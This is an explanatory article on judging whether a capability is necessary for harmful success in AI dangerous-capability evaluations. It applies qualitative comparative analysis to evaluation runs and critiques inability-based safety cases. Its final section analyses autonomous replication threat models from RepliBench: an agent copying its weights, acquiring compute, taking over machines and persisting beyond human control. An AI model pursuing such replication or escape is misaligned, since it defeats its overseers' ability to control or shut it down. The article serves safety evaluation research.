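# Testing whether a capability is necessary for harmful success, using AI evaluation data

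## What it means for a capability to be necessary, and why evaluators want to know

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a country's infrastructure. Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they test for capabilities it would require. A capability here is something that a model, alone or with its tools and users, can do when evaluators prompt and equip it properly. Evaluators argue that capability X is necessary for the harm, meaning that nobody can cause the harm without it, and that the model does not provide X. They conclude that the model is safe in that respect.

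The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of testing practice by an industry body of AI developers, uses wet-lab skill as an example, meaning the hands-on ability to carry out laboratory procedures. If experts believe this skill is a bottleneck for novices attempting a biological attack, evaluators would test whether a model can enable novices to carry out laboratory protocols.

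If the experts are right and the model fails the test, the barrier remains, no matter how widely the model is shared or how much biology it was trained on. If they are right and the model passes, other barriers may still keep an attack out of reach. If they are wrong, failing the test provides no reassurance, because a novice who finds a way around the bench work could still use the model for everything else. The Forum offers the bottleneck only as an illustration, not as an established finding. Researchers have run a relevant laboratory trial with novices.

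### Four possible cases

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. It ends in success or failure, and the capability is either present or absent. Success here means harmful success, in which the model completes the hazardous task or, far more often, a safe proxy that evaluators use in its place.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | Fits necessity | Fits necessity, counts against sufficiency |
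| **Capability absent** | Violation: counts against necessity | Fits necessity |

A capability is necessary for success if every successful run has it, and sufficient if every run that has it succeeds. Only a success without the capability can refute necessity. Runs that have the capability but fail, however many there are, show only that success requires other things too.

Correlation is a weaker relation than necessity, and measuring it uses all four combinations of capability (present or absent) and outcome (success or failure). Suppose that in 100 hypothetical runs, 40 succeed and 10 fail with the capability, while 5 succeed and 45 fail without it. The success rate is 80 percent with the capability and 10 percent without it, so most analysts would call the capability important. It still isn't necessary, because five runs caused harm without it. Those five runs matter more than the other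 95 to someone deciding whether to release a model that lacks the capability.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, supply real counts, though for a different purpose. They built a hacking exercise for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The agent must find a generated value on one of several networked services, carry out a fixed series of other actions (2, 8 or 20 of them), and then use the value to reach the final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 15 attempts:

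| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Found the value** | 5 | 1 |
| **Never found it** | 0 | 9 |

The violation cell is empty for Flash and for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the value and succeeded in all 15 of its runs. Pro had no runs without the value, so it could not have broken the rule, and its perfect record is no evidence that the condition matters. Flash had nine runs without the value that could have broken the rule by succeeding, but all nine failed.

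### Necessary by design, in the data, or in the world

Even Flash's table is little evidence about hacking in general, because Shao and colleagues designed the task to require the value, so the violation cell was bound to be zero before any model ran. Such necessity by design is useful for diagnosis because evaluators can see where on a known path an agent stopped. But an intruder in a real network may have another path, and Shao and colleagues limit their conclusions to the controlled settings they studied.

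A capability is necessary in the data if no run in a particular collection succeeded without it, even though the task's design did not require it. This finding depends on which runs were collected. A new model, a new tool or a task that can be solved another way could produce a success without the capability.

For safety decisions, a capability is necessary if removing it would prevent the harm, even with the attacker free to try something else. This is a causal claim, and a capability can meet the logical definition, that the harm never occurs without it, when the causal claim is false. For example, lightning never occurs without thunder, so thunder is logically necessary for lightning, but muffling the thunder would not stop the lightning.

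*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), a paper on whether language models reason, sets the logical definitions beside a counterfactual measure, the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′)

Here x is the condition and y the outcome, a prime marks absence, and the subscript stands for an intervention. Among cases in which neither the condition nor the outcome occurred, PS is the chance that the outcome would have occurred had someone supplied the condition. The standard counterpart for necessity turns this round:

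PN = P(y′<sub>x′</sub> | x, y)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the capability, among cases where the capability was present and the harm occurred. An ordinary evaluation cannot measure PN because it records only what happened with the capability, not what would have happened in the same case without it. The closest evidence comes from a removal test, which takes the capability away and checks whether success stops.

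Shao and colleagues ran the opposite kind of experiment, in which they added help. Transcripts suggested that Flash often failed because it kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been exploring the web services. They therefore gave some runs a short message explaining which service used which protocol, and gave matched runs a placebo message of the same length. Flash found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the guidance and 57 of 87 with the placebo. This indicates that the confusion caused some of the failures, but the guidance was not necessary, since 57 runs succeeded without it.

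They then repeated the experiment unchanged on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the effect reversed: 72 of 91 runs found the value with the guidance and 90 of 91 with the placebo. Finding the value was also no longer the main difficulty, since only 90 of the newer model's 249 runs that found it went on to succeed, compared with 205 of 210 for the older model. "Working out the protocols" was therefore the bottleneck for the older model but not for its successor.

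### Possessed or exercised

Someone has to decide whether the capability was present in each run. They can record whether the model possesses it, using a separate test, which gives all of that model's runs the same value. Or they can record whether the model exercised it in each run, by having a reader or a program check the transcript.

The choice can change what the table shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in six of fifteen runs, so it clearly can find it. If evaluators record that ability as possessed, all fifteen runs go in the top row, with five successes and ten failures. The bottom row is then empty, so the runs can't test whether the ability is necessary. If evaluators record the ability as exercised, nine of the failures go in the bottom row, and the runs do offer a test.

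Coding by possession can also create false violations. Whether a model passes a test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new supporting software from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would have recorded the skill as absent. If the same model had later broken into a system, the evaluator would have wrongly counted the break-in as a success without that skill.

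Transcripts avoid that mistake but introduce others. A run that never reaches the point where a skill could be used gives no evidence about that skill. Nine of Flash's ten failures look like failures to reuse a value, but the model never had a value to reuse in any of the nine. A model may also have a skill and not use it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists distinguishing this from a lack of the capability as an open problem. Finally, coders who know how a run ended may be quicker to see the capability in successful runs, which would empty the violation cell even if the capability weren't necessary.

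### How testing practice relies on necessity

The Forum's report describes three common kinds of assessment, and each leans on a different relation between capability and harm.

Relative assessments compare a new model with an older one that developers have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, developers infer that its risk is no higher. This inference relies on correlation, and the Forum advises choosing benchmarks that closely track broader capabilities. Developers don't have to identify a capability that the harm requires.

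Bottleneck assessments depend directly on necessity. Domain experts study historical precedent, identify the barriers that have held attackers back, and specify what a model would have to do to remove them. Frontier Model Forum guidance then allows developers to conclude that risk is low, even before any safeguards, if the model lacks one or more of these abilities. In biology, the threshold may be expert performance, so developers can treat the barrier as intact if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks. If overcoming each barrier really is necessary, one missing ability is enough to conclude that risk is low, but the whole conclusion may then rest on a single expert judgement.

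Threat simulations avoid this assumption. Evaluators ask novices to imitate the core steps of an attack safely, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. If it makes little difference, developers don't need a theory about which skill was missing. However, the method is expensive, and because of legal and safety limits it also relies on stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The Forum suggests that developers also use such studies to check their assumptions about bottlenecks, which is close to testing whether a capability is necessary.

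The report describes how bottleneck assessments can go wrong. A model may fail at devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. A model that fails now may pass next year with newer tools. Two models, one strong on ideas and the other on implementation, can together get past barriers that stop each of them alone. Each model is then a substitute, something that fills the role of the capability thought necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that several moderate abilities within one system may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them.

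The same assumption appears more formally in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four families. The simplest is the inability argument, that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies for causing the harm and designs a proxy task for each. Developers then show that the model fails these tasks even after being trained to do them.

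In symbols, let H be the harm, S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub> the strategies and T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub> the matching tasks. The argument needs two implications:

H ⇒ S<sub>1</sub> or S<sub>2</sub> or … or S<sub>n</sub>

S<sub>i</sub> ⇒ T<sub>i</sub>, for every i

If both hold and the model can do none of the tasks, the harm is impossible for it. The upper line requires that the red team has missed no strategy that matters. The lower line is a claim that every task on the list is necessary, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Clymer and colleagues use setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, as an illustrative sign that a system could support itself financially on the internet. A system that fails to open the account might still earn money some other way. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show a margin of safety, for instance by proving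 that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks. They rate the argument weak for very powerful systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the inability argument to cyberattacks, and note that developers at the time relied largely on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. They start with the easiest ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning is sound if harder attacks require everything the easier ones do, but less so for a model with uneven skills, which might fail a beginner's exercise and still manage something an expert would find difficult. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, they fall back on monitoring after release.

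Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since better elicitation may always bring out more. They also question the hope that harmless "precursor" capabilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. A third factor could produce both at once, in which case the precursor would have accompanied the dangerous capability in every model so far without being necessary for it.

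It is hard to tell which capabilities are strictly necessary for a dangerous task. The forum post *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* suggests listing 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities and asking which risks each combination might enable. In principle, this would show which capabilities are necessary for a risk, because every combination that enables the risk would include them. But 15 capabilities already make 32,768 combinations, and 50 make about a quadrillion. The judgement about each combination would also still be somebody's opinion. The post took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and its author concedes that the analysis may prove intractable.

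None of this work counts violations in evaluation results, although two measures for doing so exist. Consistency is the share of successes in which the condition was present, and coverage is the share of cases with the condition that are successes. A search of the main preprint server for computer science found no study that computed either measure on dangerous-capability results, although one may exist elsewhere.

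Where AI research uses these measures, it applies them to the people who use AI. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) looked for conditions necessary for students to intend to hide their AI use, and found none that reached the customary consistency of 0.90. *Exploring User Acceptance Of Portable Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2024) applied the same threshold to people's willingness to adopt an AI assistant. Both first had to convert survey answers into degrees of membership between 0 and 1. Evaluation runs are often simpler to code, since an agent either reaches a checkpoint or does not.

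## Consistency and coverage, worked through on evaluation runs

Consistency and coverage come from qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which social scientists use when they have too many cases to study each one closely but too few for ordinary statistics. Researchers record which sets each case belongs to. If the cases are countries, one set might be countries whose state broke down and another might be countries that had a social revolution. If every country in the revolution set is also in the breakdown set, breakdown may be necessary for revolution.

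Most QCA studies look for combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome, and accept that several different combinations may lead to it. Necessity requires a separate test. The sociologist who founded the method, Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research*, gave two measures for it in 2006:

Consistency = Σ min(X<sub>i</sub>, Y<sub>i</sub>) / Σ Y<sub>i</sub>

Coverage = Σ min(X<sub>i</sub>, Y<sub>i</sub>) / Σ X<sub>i</sub>

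Here X<sub>i</sub> is the degree to which case i has the condition, Y<sub>i</sub> is the degree to which it has the outcome, min is the smaller of the two, and Σ sums over all cases. With evaluation data, each run is a case, the capability is the condition and harmful success is the outcome.

### Yes-or-no data

In the simplest version, every score is 0 or 1. The smaller of X and Y is then 1 only when a run has the capability and succeeds, so the numerator of both formulas is the number of such runs. Consistency is that number divided by the number of successful runs, and coverage is that number divided by the number of runs with the capability.

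In an example with invented numbers, agents make 200 independent attempts to break into a simulated company network. Evaluators suspect that a break-in requires a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, so they check each transcript to see whether the agent wrote one.

| Strict coding (constructed) | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working exploit** | 38 | 62 | 100 |
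| **No working exploit** | 2 | 98 | 100 |

Consistency is 38/40, or 0.95. The two violations are runs in which the agent found an employee's password and logged in. Coverage is 38/100, or 0.38, which is the success rate of the runs with a working exploit.

Now suppose that a second team codes the same 200 transcripts more loosely and counts any exploit code, whether or not it worked.

| Loose coding (constructed) | Success | Failure | Total |
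|---|---|---|---|
| **Some exploit code** | 40 | 155 | 195 |
| **No exploit code** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Consistency rises to 1.00, because both agents that logged in with a password had also written some broken exploit code. Coverage falls to 40/195, or 0.21. The break-ins are the same as before, and two of them still did not depend on an exploit.

Ragin advises researchers to establish consistency before calculating coverage, because coverage means little when many successes lack the condition. An evaluator who checked only consistency would prefer the loose coding, although it is the worse test.

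### Conditions that nearly every run meets

The loose coding produces trivial necessity, in which a condition has perfect consistency mainly because nearly every case has it. In Ragin's example, people may need a grievance to start a social movement, but almost every society has grievances, so a lack of them can rarely be what prevents a movement. In the loosely coded data, only five runs lacked exploit code, so only those five could have succeeded without it.

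Low coverage, which Ragin treats as the sign of a trivial condition, also occurs whenever success is rare, as it often is in tests of dangerous tasks. If only four of the 200 runs had succeeded, all of them among the 100 with a working exploit, coverage would be 0.04. The condition would still be far from universal, because half the runs would have lacked a working exploit.

Schneider and Wagemann, two specialists in QCA, proposed a measure in 2012 that handles this better. *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter in a guide to QCA software, gives their formula for the relevance of necessity:

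Relevance = Σ (1 − X<sub>i</sub>) / Σ (1 − min(X<sub>i</sub>, Y<sub>i</sub>))

With yes-or-no data, the numerator counts the runs without the capability, and the denominator counts every run except the successes that have it. The strict coding scores 100/162, or 0.62, and the loose coding scores 5/160, or 0.03. The example with four successes scores 100/196, or 0.51, so a condition does not score as trivial just because the outcome is rare.

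The chapter applies the measures to 18 countries between the world wars. Democracy survived in eight of them. All eight were economically developed and had high literacy, so both conditions have a consistency of 1.00. But only two of the ten countries where democracy collapsed were developed, while five had high literacy. Development therefore scores 0.80 on relevance and literacy 0.50. Both could be necessary, but development separates the two groups of countries better.

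Coverage can also be misleadingly high. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs of Shao and colleagues' hacking exercise, so its coverage is 15/15, the best possible score, even though no run could have broken the rule. Its relevance is 0/0, which is undefined, so it can't be mistaken for support. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage is 5/6, or 0.83, and relevance is 9/10, or 0.90.

Relevance also has a weakness, because the result depends on which cases researchers include. The chapter illustrates this with air and fire. Air looks like a trivial condition for fire because it is present almost everywhere people try to light one. But if researchers also count the regions of outer space that have neither, air and fire become closely associated.

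Evaluators could get the same effect by accident. Suppose they added 800 runs by very weak models to the loosely coded data, and none of these runs contained exploit code or succeeded. Relevance would rise from 0.03 to 0.84, while consistency and coverage would not change. The extra runs would add almost no information, since those models would have failed with or without an exploit. A run without the capability tests necessity only if it had a realistic chance of succeeding some other way.

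### Graded data and calibration

Many capabilities come in degrees, and so does success on a long task. QCA handles this with fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership by giving each case a score from 0 to 1. The formulas stay the same. A capability is perfectly consistent with necessity if no run's success score exceeds its capability score. The capability then acts as a ceiling on success. Other researchers develop this idea by drawing ceiling lines over scatter plots.

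Four invented runs show the arithmetic:

| Run | Capability (X) | Success (Y) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Consistency is 1.6/1.7, or 0.94, and coverage is 1.6/2.5, or 0.64. Success exceeds capability only in run 2, and only by 0.1, so it lowers consistency only slightly. If that run's capability score were 0.1 instead of 0.6, consistency would fall to 0.65. Run 3 has high capability but little success, and that gap lowers coverage without affecting consistency.

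Calibration converts raw measurements into these scores. Ragin (2024) describes the usual method in *QCA Research Notes*. The researcher chooses three values of the raw measurement and assigns them scores of 0.95 for full membership of the set, 0.5 for the point where a case is as much in as out, and 0.05 for full non-membership. Software then fits an S-shaped curve through these three points. For the set of highly educated people, Ragin uses 20, 16 and 12 years of schooling.

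The three values should come from knowledge of the subject. To calibrate scores on an American military aptitude test, Ragin relied on the bands the armed forces use to sort recruits, and set full membership of the high-scoring set at the 93rd percentile. He accepts cut-offs based on the spread of the data, such as the median, only as a last resort. An evaluator calibrating exploit-writing skill could similarly set full membership at the level of a professional penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. The average score of the available models would be a much less meaningful threshold.

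A low bar gives more cases high scores on the condition, and Ragin warns that this can falsely inflate the consistency of necessity. The loose coding of the 200 transcripts had this effect, because both violations disappeared once broken code counted. Ragin asks researchers to publish their cut-offs and the reasons for them, so that readers can check them. For a safety claim, it would also help to set the bar before anyone knows which runs succeeded.

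With graded scores, a condition and its absence can also both have high consistency. *Analysis of necessity* gives five hypothetical cases in which a condition has a consistency of 1.00 and its absence has a consistency of 0.81. Most of the scores are near the middle of the scale, where a case belongs partly to a set and partly to its opposite. An evaluator with graded data should therefore calculate consistency for the absence of the capability too. If both figures are high, the data do little to support necessity.

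### How many successes are enough

Suppose a model completes a hazardous task three times and has the capability each time. Consistency is a perfect 1.0, but three cases could easily agree by chance. Ragin suggests comparing the result with a benchmark. In an example about sufficiency that works the same way for necessity, he tests whether the observed share is significantly higher than 0.65 at the customary 5 percent level. Three out of three fails this test, while 17 out of 20 passes despite its lower consistency of 0.85.

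If the true share were 0.65, the probability that all three cases in a set of three would agree is 0.65<sup>3</sup>, or 27 percent. The probability that at least 17 out of 20 would agree is only 4.4 percent. Even when every case agrees, at least seven cases are needed to pass.

A fixed benchmark doesn't protect against trivial necessity. All 40 successes in the loosely coded data had exploit code, which beats 0.65 easily, but so did 97.5 percent of all the runs. A better comparison asks how often a clean record would occur if exploit code made no difference and the 40 successes were a random draw from the 200 runs. All five runs without exploit code would then have to fall among the 160 failures:

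(160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.32

Even an irrelevant condition would therefore show no violations about 32 percent of the time. This is a hypergeometric probability, which applies to drawing without replacement. Under the strict coding, an irrelevant condition would be expected to produce about 20 violations, and the same calculation puts the chance of two or fewer at less than one in a billion. The strict coding's record of two violations is therefore far stronger evidence that the capability and success are connected than the record with none.

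Chance can also hide violations that exist. Let v be the violation rate, meaning the true share of harmful successes that occur without the capability. The probability that n independent successes include no violation is (1 − v)<sup>n</sup>. The largest v that would still produce such a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − v)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

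| Successes without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So after three clean successes, more than half of all harmful successes could still occur without the capability. Once n reaches about 20, 3/n gives nearly the same bound. The bound assumes independent runs, so it is too optimistic when most of the successes come from a few models.

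Developers deciding whether to release a model that lacks the capability need to know instead how often such a model would succeed. The same formula gives an upper bound on this rate if n counts the failed runs without the capability. The loosely coded data contain only five such runs, so the upper bound is 45 percent. In the strictly coded data, two of the 100 runs without a working exploit succeeded, and the bound is about 6 percent. The strictly coded data are therefore much more reassuring about a model that lacks the capability, even though they contain two violations and the loosely coded data contain none.

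### Thresholds set by convention

Ragin explains that most researchers who use the customary threshold of about 0.90 mean that a condition is "usually" or "almost always" necessary, and that they allow for errors in data and calibration. De Souter (2024) gives the same justification in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*. When some cases contain errors, rejecting a condition because of a single violation would be too strict.

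That tolerance is more suitable for studying revolutions than for making safety decisions. At a consistency of 0.90, one harmful success in ten happened without the supposedly necessary capability, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The strictly coded data pass the threshold comfortably even though they include two break-ins by password. Unlike historians, evaluators can reread the transcript of each violation and often rerun the task, so they can find out whether it is a coding error or a real alternative route instead of treating it as noise.

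Small allowances for exceptions also add up. If two conditions each have a consistency of 0.90 and no success lacks both, only 80 percent of successes have both. Ragin therefore tells researchers to test a combination directly, even when each condition has passed on its own. A safety argument that two capabilities are jointly necessary needs the same check.

Alternatives have the opposite effect. An evaluator who finds the two break-ins by password could change the claim to "a working exploit or a stolen password is necessary", and consistency would rise to 1.00. Adding alternatives can never lower consistency, so with enough of them almost any claim will pass. In the data on interwar democracies, an automatic search in *Analysis of necessity* found ten conditions or combinations with a consistency of at least 0.90, but only three when the search also required a relevance of 0.6. According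 to the chapter, it is up to researchers to decide which of the results make sense. A claim with alternatives may well be true, but a developer who relies on it has to show that the model lacks every one of them.

Critics also object that researchers can choose whichever threshold favours their conclusion. Ragin answers with a stepwise analysis, in which the researcher lowers the threshold one step at a time and reports how the result changes. He developed it for sufficient combinations, and it works best with a moderate or large number of cases. With evaluation runs, researchers could be similarly open in a simpler way by publishing the full table of counts and describing every violation.

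### Results from random data

A more serious objection is that QCA can find patterns in noise. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed testing for this by randomly shuffling the values in a dataset, running the analysis again and checking whether it still finds patterns. Defenders of QCA replied that its safeguards, including a high consistency threshold and a minimum number of cases for each combination of conditions, would filter out random patterns.

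Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested this reply by running QCA on a very large number of random datasets. The safeguards helped, but how much depended on the data. A high consistency threshold offered little protection when nearly every case had the outcome, because almost any combination of conditions then looked sufficient. The minimum number of cases mattered more, and each increase of one roughly halved the odds of a false result.

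Gibson and Vann then turned the idea into a check on individual studies. The researcher creates 2,000 random datasets with the same number of cases and the same frequency of each condition as the real one, applies the same thresholds and counts how often QCA returns a result. They tried it on rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, in the 67 counties of Florida. With a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case, QCA found three combinations that led to rallies, all with perfect consistency, but it also returned a result in 94 percent of the random datasets. With a threshold of 0.90 and a minimum of three cases, one combination remained, and the false-result rate fell to 6 percent.

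The finding supports both sides to some extent. Common settings failed badly, and stricter ones fixed most of the problem. But it concerns searches for sufficient combinations, where the software tries many possibilities at once. Testing one capability that evaluators named in advance is less likely to produce a chance finding, and the hypergeometric calculation already does what Lieberson asked for. Shuffling the loose labels among the 200 runs would produce perfect consistency about 32 percent of the time. If evaluators instead searched through 50 capabilities for one with no violations, they would have to repeat the whole search on shuffled data to learn how often chance alone would produce one.

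### Whether failures count as evidence

The formula for consistency uses only the successes. It would give the same answer if the runs without the capability had failed five times or five thousand times. De Souter argues that this throws away evidence. "Every success has the capability" is logically equivalent to "every run without the capability fails", so whatever supports one statement supports the other. She therefore adds a measure called contrapositive coverage, which is the share of cases without the condition that also lack the outcome. (The name reflects her use of "coverage" for what Ragin calls the consistency of necessity.)

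In both of her fictional companies, 100 of the 110 motivated employees have a certain condition, so consistency is 0.91. In one company, about 95 percent of all employees have the condition, so a consistency near 0.91 would be unsurprising for any outcome, and contrapositive coverage is only 0.09. The other company has many more employees with neither the condition nor the motivation, and its contrapositive coverage is 0.91.

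The constructed runs show where this measure differs from the relevance of necessity. The last row of the table uses a version of the loosely coded data changed so that two of the five runs without exploit code succeed, while the total stays at 40 successes.

| Constructed data | Consistency | Coverage | Relevance of necessity | Contrapositive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict coding | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
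| Loose coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Loose coding with two violations | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the last row, runs without exploit code succeed 40 percent of the time and runs with it only 19 percent. Consistency is still 0.95, the same as for the strict coding. The problem shows up in contrapositive coverage, which falls to 0.60. But contrapositive coverage is perfect for the loose coding without violations, a score based on five failed runs. De Souter acknowledges that the measure depends on few cases when nearly all cases have the condition. Relevance is low in both loosely coded rows because it depends mainly on how common the condition is.

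Ragin had defended his approach in 2006 by appealing to common sense, saying that nobody would support an argument about a condition and an outcome with a detailed study of a case that barely had either. Other critics had already attacked an earlier proposal to give such cases the same weight as cases with both. De Souter accepts that the two kinds of case are generally not equally informative, but replies that this doesn't make either irrelevant.

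Her argument is persuasive for evaluations that inform a release. Subtracting contrapositive coverage from 1 gives the success rate of runs without the capability, which the developer of a model without that capability wants to know. Reports should always give this rate with the number of runs used to calculate it.

De Souter also tested her measures in a simulation. She generated 50,000 random causal structures, produced incomplete and noisy data from each, and checked whether a QCA-type method recovered true causes. Models that scored high on her measures as well as the usual ones were correct much more often. However, few models scored high on all of these measures, and many correct models did not. She also simulated only data in which at least 60 percent of cases had the outcome, and left lower rates to further research. Dangerous-capability tests often have much lower success rates.

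### Causation

None of these measures can show that a capability causes success, because the formulas only count how often two things occur together. In Ragin's words, "Causal connections are not inherent in data." Almost all heroin users once drank milk, so milk has nearly perfect consistency as a necessary condition for heroin use, but drinking milk does not lead to heroin use. Low coverage would flag this example as trivial, but even high scores on every measure would not establish causation.

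Three different explanations could produce the same strictly coded table, with the same consistency, coverage and relevance. Agents may have used working exploits to get into the network. More capable agents may have been better at everything, so that they wrote working exploits but also got in by other means. Or some agents may have got in first and then written their exploits with help from files they found inside.

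Ragin says researchers should call a condition necessary only if they also have a theory of how it works and evidence from individual cases. Transcripts can provide some of that evidence, since they record whether the exploit came before the break-in and whether the agent used it to get in. But an agent that used an exploit in all its successful runs might have looked for a password if the exploit had failed, and finding out requires a removal test.

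## Autonomous replication: required capabilities derived from a fault tree

Calculating consistency and coverage requires recorded successes, and for some harms researchers have hardly any. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI agent makes working copies of itself and spreads them across the internet without human help. Such copies could be hard to stop, because defenders would have to find and disable every one. With so few successes to study, researchers began with theory and asked which capabilities an agent would need.

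The best-known answer comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that divides replication into four capabilities:

- obtaining the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces
- getting copies to run on new machines
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power
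- persisting on those machines for long periods without coming back under human control

*RepliBench* splits each broad capability into narrower ones until they can be tested, which gives 20 families of tasks. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, one family requires an agent to open a cloud-computing account, and another tests whether a copy made by the agent can make a further copy.

Published counts of the tasks and models differ. The paper's abstract gives 86 tasks and five models. The announcement gives 65 tasks and seven models in its text but 86 tasks in a caption, so 86 is better supported. The announcement's main chart shows only the five best-performing models, which may explain the abstract's lower model count. Both sources give the same number of task families, 20, and the same main results.

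### How a fault tree identifies necessary steps

AISI derived the four capabilities with a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. They put the accident at the top, write down what could produce it, and do the same for each cause. They join causes with an AND if all of them must occur, and with an OR if any one is enough. RepliBench replaces the accident with successful replication and the causes with the agent's capabilities.

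A finished fault tree gives a list of minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that together produce the outcome but would not if any one event were missing. An event is necessary only if it appears in every minimal cut set, because any set without it can still produce the outcome.

A much simplified tree shows how a step can drop out. Suppose that an agent can get computing power only by paying for it, which takes money and a successful identity check:

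Replication = weights AND running copies AND persistence AND money AND identity check

There is only one minimal combination, so all five events are necessary. Now suppose that the agent could also take over a machine that belongs to someone else:

Replication = weights AND running copies AND persistence AND ((money AND identity check) OR takeover)

| Way of getting computing power | Minimal combination |
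|---|---|
| **Paying** | Weights, running copies, persistence, money, identity check |
| **Takeover** | Weights, running copies, persistence, takeover |

The takeover row includes neither the identity check nor money, so neither is necessary any longer. A developer whose model fails identity checks could have called it safe under the original tree, but not under this one with the same test results. To rule out replication, the developer has to show that each row contains at least one event the model can't achieve. Being unable to obtain the weights would be enough by itself. Failing the identity check would be enough only if the model also couldn't take over a machine.

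Obtaining computing power in some way is still necessary, because both rows are ways of doing so. Broad capabilities near the top of a tree are more likely to be necessary than narrow tasks at the bottom, which are more likely to have alternatives. But the broad capabilities are harder to test.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper on how to argue that a model cannot deceive its developers and cause harm, describes how evaluators typically build inability arguments. They break the harmful outcome into the capabilities it requires, choose tasks to measure them, and convert the results into probabilities that the model can do each task. Accurate probabilities do not make the argument sound if the fault tree is missing a branch.

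*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) divides replication differently, using five small tasks such as copying a program and keeping it running in the background. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. SOCK leaves out obtaining money and computing power because these are difficult to simulate, so its results can't show whether obtaining them is necessary. RepliBench does test obtaining resources, but has no complete replications to compare the results with.

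### What the component results support

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Black and colleagues tested, scored above 50 percent on pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. Models could rent computing power and copy weights that had simple protection. They had trouble passing identity checks, copying better-protected weights and setting up copies that would keep running.

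A pass@10 score of 50 percent is a low bar for having a capability. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>

This exceeds 50 percent once p is above about 6.7 percent, so a model can pass the threshold while failing 93 percent of its attempts. A score below 50 percent doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts scores about 40 percent, and an agent that can keep trying may need only one success.

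AISI draws a cautious conclusion from the benchmark. "Under the model we are considering", it argues, models that "can't perform all these tasks" probably can't replicate autonomously. The wording leaves open whether a model must fail one task or every task. With R for replication and T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub> for the tasks, the two readings are:

Failing any one task rules out replication: R ⇒ T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> and … and T<sub>n</sub>

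Only failing every task rules it out: R ⇒ T<sub>1</sub> or T<sub>2</sub> or … or T<sub>n</sub>

If failing one task is enough to rule out autonomous replication, then every task is necessary. That is a strong claim, because the tasks include passing a particular identity check. The weaker reading, that replication is ruled out only when a model fails every task, is easy to accept but offers no reassurance about a model that does well in 15 families. AISI's suggestion that a few key tasks are holding models back fits the stronger reading.

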